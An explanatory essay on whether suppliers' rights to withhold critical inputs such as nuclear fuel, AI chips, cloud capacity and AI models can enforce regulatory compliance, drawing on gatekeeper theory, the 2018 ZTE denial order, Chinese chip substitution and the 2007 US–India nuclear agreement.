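# Can suppliers' rights to withhold critical inputs enforce regulatory compliance?

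## What it means to enforce a rule by withholding supply

Governments mostly enforce their rules directly, by inspecting, fining, suing and prosecuting, but they can also enforce them through trade. A supplier can make a buyer follow a rule by threatening to stop deliveries the buyer depends on, as when a country runs its power stations on foreign uranium or a company runs its business on another company's computers. The classic cases come from nuclear trade. Since the 1950s, supplying states have sold reactors and fuel on condition that buyers use them peacefully and admit inspectors. More recently, governments and companies have claimed a similar power over advanced chips, rented computing capacity and AI models.

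The method's legal basis is a withholding right, which is a supplier's reserved power to refuse, suspend or end supply if a stated condition is met. The right has force only over a critical input, meaning a good or service that the buyer needs to keep operating and cannot quickly replace. A supplier may hold the right for decades without ever stopping supply (a cut-off). It is then hard to tell whether the right affected the buyer, who may have followed the rule for fear of losing supply or may never have wanted to break it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from disputes in which a buyer broke a rule or came close to doing so.

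### Legal bases, and whose rule it is

The simplest basis for withholding supply is a clause in a commercial contract that lets the supplier suspend or end deliveries if the buyer takes a specified action, such as reselling the goods to a third country or refusing an audit. The supplier decides whether to invoke or waive the clause. A buyer that disputes the breach can go to court.

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled good. The government can attach conditions to the licence, refuse it or withdraw it, so officials, not the manufacturer, decide whether the good may be exported. A chip maker that loses its licence must stop shipping even if it is satisfied with its customer and would lose a large order.

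One state's right to withhold nuclear material from another usually rests on a cooperation agreement, a treaty-level agreement that sets the conditions of supply. The most important condition is safeguards, the inspections that verify that material stays in peaceful use. Full-scope safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no imported material. Because both parties are sovereign and there is often no court to decide whether the buyer has broken the agreement, disputes over this tend to become diplomatic.

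A single delivery can fall under a contract, a licence and a cooperation agreement at once, as American fuel for India's Tarapur power station did. Any one party can then stop the delivery, and it can resume only when all of them consent. The supplier therefore cannot guarantee that a customer's good behaviour will keep the supply flowing, because the supplier's own government may still block it.

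Whatever the legal basis for withholding supply, the supplier may be enforcing public law, such as a sanctions statute, which binds the buyer whether or not it agreed. It may be enforcing a promise the buyer made to a government, for example to keep imported chips inside the country or to open a reactor to inspectors. Or it may be enforcing its own terms of use. An AI developer that forbids customers to use its model for mass surveillance has imposed a use restriction, which is a contract term that rules out named purposes. In many places, a customer would break no law by ignoring it.

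Regulatory compliance in the strict sense covers public law and promises to governments. A supplier that enforces only its own terms may have excellent reasons, but it wrote the rule, it judges the breach, and it may profit from the outcome. The two kinds of rule are sometimes hard to separate, because terms of use often repeat the law and a regulator can order a company to write a term it would not have chosen.

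### Kraakman's gatekeeper

The theory behind this kind of enforcement comes from corporate law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should impose liability on people who neither committed the misconduct nor chiefly profited from it, but who might have prevented it. The standard example is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper is a private third party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation the wrongdoer needs, and Kraakman called the liability imposed on such parties "gatekeeper liability". For example, if a company cannot sell shares without an auditor's signature, an auditor who refuses to sign false accounts stops the fraudulent sale. The state then only has to give the auditor a sufficient reason to refuse, usually by penalising auditors who sign anyway, and does not have to catch the fraudster.

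Kraakman did not think this would work everywhere. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes his four criteria for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper. First, the misconduct must be serious and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must be missing or inadequate. Third, the gatekeeper must be someone who "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", regardless of what wrongdoers prefer or who else they could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

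The criteria of seriousness and missing incentives help determine whether the state should conscript a gatekeeper at all. Reliability and affordable detection help determine whether gatekeeping will succeed, and they matter just as much when a supplier acts on its own initiative. The words "can and will" require a supplier to be both able and willing to stop the buyer. A sole supplier may be able to do so but not want to, and a scrupulous supplier with ten competitors cannot stop the buyer by refusing to sell.

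Zittrain's own history includes a good example of regulators losing power. Regulators of the early internet could put pressure on the companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material. Peer-to-peer file sharing then removed much of the need for these intermediaries. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court ruled for copyright owners against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, but users could by then do without the company. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software.

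How much a gatekeeper can notice depends on its relationship with the wrongdoer. In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman, a "bouncer" turns away parties who fail some simple test, whereas a "chaperone" has a long and close relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A company that ships chips is close to a bouncer, because it can check the buyer's name and the destination but sees little afterwards. A compute provider, which rents out computing capacity, deals with its customers every day and could in principle act more like a chaperone.

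Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. A gatekeeper that faces a heavy penalty for letting one wrongdoer through, and none for turning away honest customers, has reason to turn away many of them. The result is over-compliance, in which a supplier refuses lawful business for fear of breaking a rule. Zittrain cites an argument by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much in this way. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, is more sceptical. Gatekeeper liability supplements the direct liability of individuals and companies, so its defenders have to show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would. The conditions for showing this are numerous and hard to establish. Anyone who proposes a withholding right should likewise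 expect to be asked why fining the buyer would not be enough.

The theory also has a gap when applied to supply disputes. The auditor can make the fraud impossible by refusing to sign, because the fraud requires the signature. A breach may not require the supplier's input. A state might build a bomb with material from its own reactor and then lose imported fuel for a power station that had nothing to do with the bomb. The cut-off would penalize the state without preventing the breach. Unlike prevention, a penalty works only if the buyer values the supply more than the forbidden conduct.

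### Van Loo's enforcer-firm

Penalties are more prominent in the work of the law professor Rory Van Loo. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators have turned some of the largest companies in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals into "enforcer-firms", which must police the other businesses they deal with. Regulators impose this duty through court orders, formal rules and guidance documents.

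The firm must first write rules into its contracts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, told financial institutions in 2016 that their contracts with service providers should contain "appropriate and enforceable consequences" for compliance failures. The Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies to reserve a right to audit their contractors' facilities. The Environmental Protection Agency required BP to include certain provisions in any new drilling rig contract, among them a duty to join an industry safety group. Regulators generally leave the exact wording to the firm. The firm must then inspect the businesses it contracts with and pressure or punish those that break the rules. When Pfizer finds a violation, it can remove the supplier from its list of qualified suppliers or report it to the Food and Drug Administration.

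Van Loo distinguishes such mandates from milder arrangements. Some firms monitor others purely out of self-interest, as when a bank inspects land securing a loan to check that the borrower hasn't polluted it. The law can also encourage monitoring without requiring it. For example, a drug company has a motive to audit its ingredient supplier if it is liable for the supplier's violations. Withholding rights vary in the same way. An AI developer might adopt a use restriction voluntarily, out of fear of liability, or on a regulator's order, and the wording could be the same in each case. Only a regulator's order gives somebody outside the company standing to complain when the company doesn't act on a breach. Van Loo does not endorse the enforcer-firm, which he considers too new and too little studied for strong conclusions.

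Van Loo's account of why enforcer-firms are powerful does not transfer easily to suppliers, because the enforcer-firm is usually the client of the businesses it polices. Pfizer buys from its ingredient suppliers, for example, and American Express hires its call centres. The enforcer-firm's main sanction is to stop buying, which can ruin a small contractor. Van Loo contrasts this with the auditor that the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire in 2012 to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the moral responsibility of gatekeepers, identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist primarily to sell services for a fee, not to detect misconduct.

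A supplier of fuel, chips or AI models is in the same position as an auditor. The buyer pays it, a cut-off costs it revenue from the first day, and the buyer will look for another seller. A supplier can be stronger than an auditor when the buyer has no alternative. According to Van Loo's brief history of stock exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of trades even in New York in the early 1900s. Brokers could do business in offices, in coffee houses and on the street, so exclusion from the exchange was a mild penalty. Reforms over the following decades made the exchanges harder to avoid, but no federal law required every broker to register until 1983. Sometimes a technical monopoly leaves the buyer without alternatives. Otherwise, the law has to remove them by binding competing suppliers as well.

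Facebook's dealings with outside developers are the closest of Van Loo's cases to a supply relationship. Facebook gave developers access to its platform and its users' data, and its terms reserved a right to audit their apps. A developer who lost that access could hardly find the same users elsewhere. Yet the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from millions of accounts, and in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook had taken developers at their word when they said they would not sell data. Facebook could have shut out developers who depended on it, but it had not been checking what they did.

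### From uranium to chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the clearest claim that withholding supply can enforce rules on AI as it does on nuclear material. It proposes that the United States and its allies found a group of states that would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and coordinate to keep non-members from undercutting either effort, including through export controls on chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe writes that the power to exclude noncomplying states from chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement", much as control of highly enriched uranium undergirds the regulation of atomic energy.

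A central organisation would issue standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and remedy lapses. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this loss would hurt, based on figures for the supply chain in 2024. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the chain's total value. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them.

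In this scheme, denying chips to outsiders is meant to keep them from building dangerous systems, which is prevention in Kraakman's sense. For members, the prospect of losing chips is a penalty that gives them a reason to obey. Benefit-sharing would add a reward for compliance. O'Keefe notes that this could backfire if a state took its share of chips and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and then left. Unlike nuclear fuel, which a reactor uses up and must replace, chips that have already been delivered keep working after supply is cut off.

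O'Keefe acknowledges weaknesses in his analogy. AI chips have far more harmless and beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium, so cutting off supply would disrupt a great deal of innocent activity. Nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop, and he does not claim to know whether monitoring, verification and enforcement for AI are possible at a cost that states would accept. The scheme also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments police them in good faith. A government that builds AI systems itself, or wants its national champion to win, may not enforce the rules in good faith. China was also trying to establish its own chip industry, and O'Keefe concedes that success would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China joined it.

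The point about China seems the most damaging of these, because buyers who can get chips elsewhere have no reason to fear being cut off, whereas costly inspection only makes a withholding right more expensive to run. *Chips for Peace* is a proposal with no record of its own, so the case for it has to rest on what happened when states and companies tried to withhold fuel, chips or software.

### Questions for judging a withholding right

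This material raises five questions, and a bad answer to any one of them can undermine enforcement. A buyer's total dependence is of no use if nobody can detect the breach, and even perfect monitoring achieves little if the supplier is unwilling to lose the sale.

Judging whether a buyer is dependent requires knowing how long its stocks would last, who else could sell to it, and whether those sellers would also refuse. The answer also depends on the time frame, since a buyer that could build a substitute in five years is still exposed to a cut-off this winter.

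A right to withhold supply is usable only if the clause, licence condition or treaty term that grants it covers the breach that occurs, which may not be the one the drafters imagined. The holder must also be able to invoke the right without breaching the contract or breaking some other law.

A formal right to inspect does not guarantee that breaches will be visible. In one of Van Loo's examples, Citibank reviewed telephone conversations at its call centres, but the staff worked out which calls the bank would review and broke the rules only on the others.

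A supplier loses revenue when it cuts off a buyer, and a state may lose an ally. The buyer knows this, and will doubt any threat that it thinks would be too damaging for the supplier or state to carry out.

A buyer threatened with losing supply may comply, as the supplier intends. It may also turn to a rival supplier, start making the input itself, or go to court. A government that buys from a company can often regulate, blacklist or prosecute that company as well.

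## Testing whether the buyer can do without the input

If a supplier cuts off a buyer that has stockpiled the input, the harm begins when the stock runs out and ends when a substitute arrives. A test of dependence therefore has to estimate both dates. They vary widely between reactor fuel, chips, cloud capacity and AI models, mainly because the buyer takes possession of some of these inputs and only has access to others.

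### Four inputs after a cut-off

Most light-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear reactor, shut down to refuel every 12 to 24 months and replace about a third of their fuel each time. A cut-off could therefore close a power station within weeks if it came just before a refuelling, but may have no effect for a year or more if it came just after one. Enriched uranium takes up little space, so an operator can also store several reloads. Changing supplier is slower than in most commodity markets because manufacturers build fuel assemblies for particular reactor designs and safety regulators have to approve a new make. India did, however, find replacement fuel for its Tarapur station.

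Because delivered chips keep working, their supplier has little leverage over the owner. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over roughly five or six years, which is a fair guide to service life, though an owner may retire an AI chip sooner if a newer one does the same work with less electricity. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and stop when a licence expires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes such metering as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips in use had it. Until then, a cut-off affects only the owner's supply of spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

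Losing the next generation of chips matters most to a buyer that wants to build the most capable AI systems. According to Ansari, the computing used to train such systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a set of chips just sufficient for a leading training run at the cut-off would provide a quarter of the computing such a run needed a year later, and a sixteenth after two years. A buyer with more modest aims is much better off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The buyer's old chips could therefore soon produce models as good as today's best, even as its rivals moved further ahead.

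A buyer of cloud capacity holds no stock, so its work stops when the provider closes its account, which can take minutes. Moving a large customer to another provider more often takes months than days, and the time depends heavily on how much of the customer's software relies on the first provider's own services. As a benchmark, the European Union's Data Act normally requires a provider to complete a customer's switch within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months, and allows up to seven months for the switch if a faster move is technically unfeasible. These limits assume that the old provider helps, but a customer that has lost its account may have to rebuild from its own backups.

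The customer must also find a provider with enough free capacity. Barnett says training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and few companies are likely to have that many idle. Smaller customers can find capacity more easily. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or move it to another jurisdiction.

An AI model can be the easiest of these inputs to withdraw or the hardest, depending on where it runs. If the developer hosts the model, it can refuse the customer's next request over the internet. The customer then has to adapt its software to another model and test it again. If the developer has handed over the weights, the customer can run the model on its own machines indefinitely. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a few chips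 are enough to run a model that took many thousands to train. Nobody can readily verify that a customer has deleted every copy. The developer can still withhold new versions and technical help, but not the model itself. Anyone who wants a right to withhold a model should therefore settle who will host it before drafting the clause.

### The buyer's calculation

A buyer deciding whether to obey can compare the cost of compliance with the loss it expects from a cut-off. Let *d* be its loss for each day without the input, *S* the number of days its stock will last, *T* the number of days until a substitute arrives, and *p* the probability that a breach leads to a cut-off. Then

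expected loss = *p* × *d* × (*T* − *S*),

and the loss is zero if the substitute arrives before the stock runs out. The buyer complies if compliance costs less than this expected loss. The cost of compliance includes any profit or advantage that the breach would have brought.

In an invented example, a buyer would lose $2 million a day without the input, a substitute would take 380 days to arrive, the chance of a cut-off is 50%, and compliance would cost $100 million.

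| Stock | Days without supply | Loss if the cut-off happens | Expected loss | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 180 | $360 million | $180 million | Comply |
| 280 days | 100 | $200 million | $100 million | No difference |
| 340 days | 40 | $80 million | $40 million | Do not comply |

The buyer should comply if it has 200 days of stock but not if it has 340, even though its daily need for the input is the same. With 340 days, a more determined supplier would not change the result, because even a certain cut-off would lose the buyer $80 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

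A buyer can therefore stockpile the input instead of obeying the rule. Raising its stock from 200 to 340 days saves money if the extra stock costs less than $60 million, because the buyer would still expect to lose $40 million and compliance would cost $100 million. A buyer that receives a long warning can also reduce *T* by ordering a substitute early. A supplier that tests dependence when it signs the contract has to repeat the test later, since the buyer's stock and *T* may both have changed.

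The strength of the threat also depends on how much a breach adds to the risk of a cut-off, so an unreliable supplier has a weaker threat. Suppose the buyer with 200 days of stock puts the chance of losing supply at 50 percent if it breaks the rule and 30 percent even if it obeys, perhaps because it expects the supplier's government to block exports for unrelated reasons. Compliance then lowers its expected loss by only $72 million, so it will not pay $100 million to comply.

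The formula also simplifies the loss. If the substitute is worse than the original, part of the daily loss continues after it arrives. A company may also go bankrupt before the substitute arrives, and multiplying the daily loss by the number of days is then a poor measure of what the company could lose.

### ZTE, 2017–2018

The clearest case of a company facing that kind of loss is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In March 2017 it settled American charges that it had illegally shipped equipment to Iran and North Korea and obstructed the investigation. It admitted 380 violations of the export regulations, and the combined civil and criminal penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. The settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from obtaining goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. The Bureau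 of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers those rules, also suspended the order. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018), BIS could activate it if ZTE failed to meet any part of the agreement or violated the export regulations again. ZTE also had to submit six audit reports and answer requests for information truthfully.

BIS gave its account of the breach in an order in the Federal Register (2018). In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE assured the American government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the original violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on them, including their pay and bonuses. ZTE's lawyers admitted in March that the letters had contained false statements. The company had issued the promised reprimands only after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees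 concerned had received their bonuses for 2016. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April.

ZTE (2018) called the penalty unfair. It said that it had identified and reported the problem itself, that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017, and that BIS had acted before the investigation was complete. The self-reporting claim is weak, because ZTE admitted the problem a month after BIS had asked about these same employees. BIS said it did not simply collect the suspended $300 million because ZTE had already paid $892 million without becoming truthful, and a further fine of about a third of that amount was unlikely to reform it. This reasoning is an answer to sceptics of gatekeeper liability, who ask why direct penalties would not be enough.

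ZTE had enough chips to last about one month, or two with the supplies its agents held, according to an estimate based on its annual report (Asia Times, 2018). The National reported that ZTE essentially ran out of inventory within a month, could not replenish it, and suspended phone sales on its own website and on a large Chinese online marketplace. By 9 May, 24 days after the order, the company's "major operating activities" had ceased, according to ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018).

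Most of ZTE's components came from outside the United States. JD Supra gives an estimate that American companies provided 25 to 30 percent of the components in its products. ChinaFile's *Chinese Telecoms Gear Maker ZTE Fighting U.S. Export Ban*, an article about an earlier American restriction, puts American semiconductor companies' share of its component supplies at 10 to 15 percent. It also quotes an analyst who thought ZTE would find it very difficult to replace the chips it bought from two of them, Xilinx and Altera. A network device cannot be sold with a chip missing, so the supplier of a chip the buyer cannot replace can stop production even if it provides a small share of the buyer's total purchases. An assessment of dependence therefore has to look for the components without a substitute.

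The second settlement came on 8 June, 54 days after the cut-off. ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018) lists its terms:

- ZTE would pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in an escrow account, which BIS could claim if the company broke the agreement.
- Within 30 days it would replace its entire board and that of its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, and dismiss all senior leaders from the rank of senior vice president upwards, along with anyone else responsible for the misconduct.
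- It would pay for an independent compliance coordinator, who would report equally to the company's leadership and to BIS, and it would submit nine audit reports.
- A new denial order, this time for ten years, would remain suspended as long as ZTE complied.

ZTE paid, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the cut-off on 13 July. *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lets BIS activate the new order at any time during the ten years. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had already said on television, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

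This is a strong case for the method because the link between the cut-off and the buyer's response is easy to see. ZTE said publicly that it could not operate, and within two months it accepted outside supervision and the removal of its leadership, which few companies would accept to avoid an ordinary fine. Politics also affected the outcome. International Trade Insights (2018) recounts that in May President Trump announced he had told the Commerce Department to help ZTE get "back into business". His intervention probably explains why the cut-off ended so soon, but it does not explain ZTE's concessions well, since a company confident of a presidential rescue would have had less reason to make them.

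ZTE's extreme dependence gave BIS great power over it once supply had stopped, but the threat of a cut-off had not made the company obey beforehand. When ZTE sent its letter of July 2017, it already knew that a false statement could activate the denial order. It had about a month's stock, and to comply it only had to reprimand some employees and cut their bonuses by 30 to 50 percent. On any plausible figures, honesty would have cost far less than the expected loss from lying, unless ZTE thought that BIS would almost certainly never find out or never act. The managers who protected their colleagues' bonuses may also not have been considering the company's interests at all.

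The right belonged to the American government, which limits what a private supplier can learn from the case. Qualcomm, whose processors ZTE used in its phones, did not decide to stop supplying ZTE and could not decide to resume. The denial order bound all American suppliers, so ZTE could not replace one with another. If Qualcomm alone had suspended deliveries under its own contract, ZTE could still have bought Xilinx and Altera chips and might have found another maker of phone processors. The suppliers also lost sales, while the government collected the fines. A company that reserves a similar right in its own contracts will have less power over the buyer than the government had, and more to lose by using it.

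### How far Chinese developers can replace American chips

China's AI developers now face a cut-off on a much larger scale. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions show how quickly a large, well-funded group of buyers can find substitutes. They do not test whether a threat produces compliance, because they apply whether or not the individual buyer has broken any rule.

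Chinese chips have taken much of the market. Baptista and Pan give figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026 in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models) to China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34 percent. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, for a share of 28 percent. Shipments of graphics processors, the type developers most often use for training, fell by 26 percent to 991,000. Shipments of other accelerators, which include chips designed for running finished models, rose by nearly 80 percent to 1.016 million. These percentages imply that shipments of graphics processors fell by about 350,000 while shipments of other accelerators rose by about 450,000, so the substitutes more than replaced the lost units.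 However, unit counts do not measure computing power, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report in Kiến Thức. He gave no sales figures, and Nvidia was still ahead in the first half of the year, according to IDC. Xu also conceded that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best and that Huawei can't meet demand in China. Chinese manufacturers still have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

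The specifications of Huawei's coming chips suggest where they are good enough to replace American ones. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), from a Russian technology site, compares the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, with Nvidia's B200. At a low numerical precision common in AI work, the Huawei chip should perform up to 2 quadrillion operations a second, against 4.5 quadrillion for the B200. Its memory should be faster, at 9.6 terabytes a second against 8, which helps particularly in running large models. The Ascend 980, expected in 2029, would reach 7.2 quadrillion operations a second, against 17.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. In both comparisons, the Huawei chip would have a little over 40 percent of the Nvidia chip's raw speed. Linking many chips into large clusters is one of the ways Huawei tries to narrow the gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s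 best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, fits this pattern. According to the Russian article, it has made its models run much faster on the Ascend 950DT but still relies on Nvidia chips to train large ones. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*, a Turkish report based on industry sources, says that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre and is helping to design their successors, which would help it move away from Nvidia. DeepSeek has also published an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia programming system on which much existing AI code depends. Such software shortens the wait for a substitute, because developers with Chinese chips still need Nvidia until they have code that runs well on them.

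There is also evidence that Chinese developers have trained on restricted American chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that their developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If the study is right, these developers still depended on American technology but could get it without American permission. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes several ways Chinese companies have obtained chips. DeepSeek used a mixture of chips bought before the ban and smuggled ones. Analysts estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. Huawei allegedly obtained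 more than two million chips from TSMC in Taiwan through front companies, which would mean that even some apparently Chinese substitutes were made abroad.

Nvidia's shrinking share also makes Chinese developers look better able to do without its chips than they are, because their own government has been restricting imports. Washington approved sales of the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip, to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Demand for computing power in China was growing at the time, so Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage now to depend less on American suppliers later. A foreign government therefore cannot assume that Beijing will choose as a company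 that wants chips this year would.

A developer that mainly runs finished models would lose a moderate amount from a cut-off, and less as Huawei's output grows. One that trains the largest models would still lose heavily, probably for some years if Huawei keeps to its published schedule. Using that dependence to enforce a rule is harder than it was with ZTE, because a supplier can only threaten to withhold what it still supplies. The United States already forbids the sale of the best chips, and Nvidia had stopped shipping even the licensed ones by November 2026. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad, but on 16 November BIS issued an interim rule against that too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented capacity was the part of the supply his industry most needed.

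## Writing a right that the supplier can lawfully use

Even a dependent buyer can defeat a cut-off if the supplier had no right to stop deliveries. The supplier would be breaking the contract, and a court could order it to resume supply or pay for the buyer's losses. A supplier therefore has to put a right to withhold in the contract before it needs to use it. The wording of that right affects how quickly the supplier can act and whether the buyer believes its threats.

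### The parts of the clause

The clause first names the events that allow the supplier to act. A narrow trigger, such as moving chips out of the country, is easy to prove, so the supplier can act quickly with little risk of losing in court. It is also easy to avoid, because a buyer can leave the chips where they are and rent them to the forbidden user. A broad trigger covers breaches that nobody foresaw but gives the buyer more to dispute. Many drafters use both. The customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists specific grounds such as late payment and insolvency, as well as any material breach and any use that could expose AWS or a third party to liability. A use restriction, such as a limit on military AI, also needs to be listed as a trigger, or the supplier may be able to sue over a breach but not stop supply.

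Someone then has to decide that the event has occurred. A supplier can act fastest if its own judgment is enough. AWS only has to "reasonably determine" that a ground exists, so in a later dispute it would defend its judgment as reasonable rather than have to prove the breach. A finding by an outside inspectorate takes longer, and the buyer may be able to obstruct it. But such a finding makes it harder for the buyer to dismiss the accusation as a pretext, and it may persuade competing suppliers to refuse the buyer too.

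Notice gives the buyer time to find a substitute while deliveries continue. In the earlier invented example, the buyer with 200 days of stock found it cheaper to comply, at a cost of $100 million. With 90 days' notice, it could order the substitute at once and still have its full stock when deliveries stopped. This would halve its time without supply to 90 days and its expected loss to $90 million, making it cheaper not to comply.

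A cure period lets the buyer correct the breach and keep its supply. This protects a buyer that made an honest mistake, but a dishonest buyer can break the rule until somebody notices and then stop without penalty. Some breaches also have no cure. A state cannot undo a nuclear test, and a company that has copied a model's weights cannot prove that it deleted them. A drafter can reduce both problems by allowing one cure period for each rule and none for deliberate or irreversible breaches.

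The supplier can reserve the right to take steps between a warning and termination, such as refusing new orders, withdrawing a single service or suspending the whole account. A threat to suspend one service for two weeks is easier to believe than a threat of termination, because termination would end the supplier's income from the contract. But small steps take time, and a buyer who expects to lose supply can use that time to stockpile.

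A wind-down period after termination keeps some supply running while the buyer moves its data or shuts down a plant safely. This weakens the penalty, but it protects bystanders, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records in the cloud, so the supplier will hesitate less to terminate. The supplier may also want the right to take back fuel or chips that the buyer still holds, though this is slow because the buyer has to hand them over.

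Liability for wrongful suspension mainly affects the supplier's willingness to act. A supplier that would owe the buyer's full losses after a mistake will wait until it is certain. AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million in a wrongful suspension could recover at most $1 million. For customers in the European Union, these limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A low cap makes the threat to suspend more credible, but it gives the supplier little reason to check its facts, which encourages over-compliance.

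The choice of forum determines whether anyone can stop a cut-off in time. A judge who can order the supplier to continue while the case is pending may end the threat of a cut-off within days. AWS's main American company sends most disputes with its customers to arbitration, and the arbitrator can also order it to restore service. If the parties have agreed only to negotiate, the supplier's decision stands until the supplier changes it.

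### The US–India agreement of 2007

The United States promised India fuel for Tarapur under a 1963 agreement, but stopped nuclear exports a few years after India's 1974 nuclear test. India therefore wanted assurances of supply in any new agreement, while American law required a right to stop supply. The two governments put both into this agreement, which entered into force in December 2008. Its text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007).

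Either side may terminate the agreement on one year's written notice, and must give its reasons. The text does not limit those reasons or mention nuclear tests. If a party cites a violation, the two governments must consider whether it was inadvertent and whether it was "material" as defined in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If the alleged violation concerns safeguards, a finding of non-compliance by the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is "a crucial factor". These requirements slow down a party that alleges a violation, but a party can avoid them by giving a different reason, such as a change in its security.

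Supply can stop well before the year is over. The parties must first consult, but the one seeking termination may "cease further cooperation" if it determines that they cannot reach an acceptable solution. The agreement sets no minimum length for the talks. Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares how the two governments explained this at home. American officials told Congress that if India tested a weapon, the United States could immediately stop all cooperation, including fuel supply. The chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission had said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". The text favours the American reading, since the party that wants to stop also decides when the talks have failed, although stopping immediately would leave little time for the required consultations.

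Under the U.S.-Indian nuclear agreement, once cooperation ends, either party may demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, along with plutonium and certain other nuclear material produced with them. It must first hold consultations that give special weight to keeping the other side's reactors running. Before removing anything, it must also pay the fair market value and the costs of removal. The agreement warns that using this right would have "profound implications" for relations between the two countries, so a president would have to accept a diplomatic crisis to use it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*, other American nuclear cooperation agreements contain no similar warning, and most expressly provide for return after a nuclear test, a provision India fought to keep out of its own agreement.

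The fuel assurances are in Article 5.6, and the termination article adds that it is not meant to reduce India's rights under them. The main ones are:

- The United States will support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors".
- If supply is disrupted anyway, the two governments will convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore it.
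- India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA will provide for "corrective measures" that India may take to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops.

These promises weaken the right to withhold fuel. In the earlier formula, a lifetime reserve raises *S*, the stock, and help from other suppliers lowers *T*, the wait for a substitute, so the expected loss from a cut-off falls towards zero. The Carnegie Endowment likewise concluded that a lifetime reserve would make the effect of a cut-off negligible. Neither the cooperation agreement nor the safeguards agreement defines the corrective measures, but they probably include running the reactors on Indian fuel without inspection. An American cut-off could therefore also end the inspections that the United States had negotiated for.

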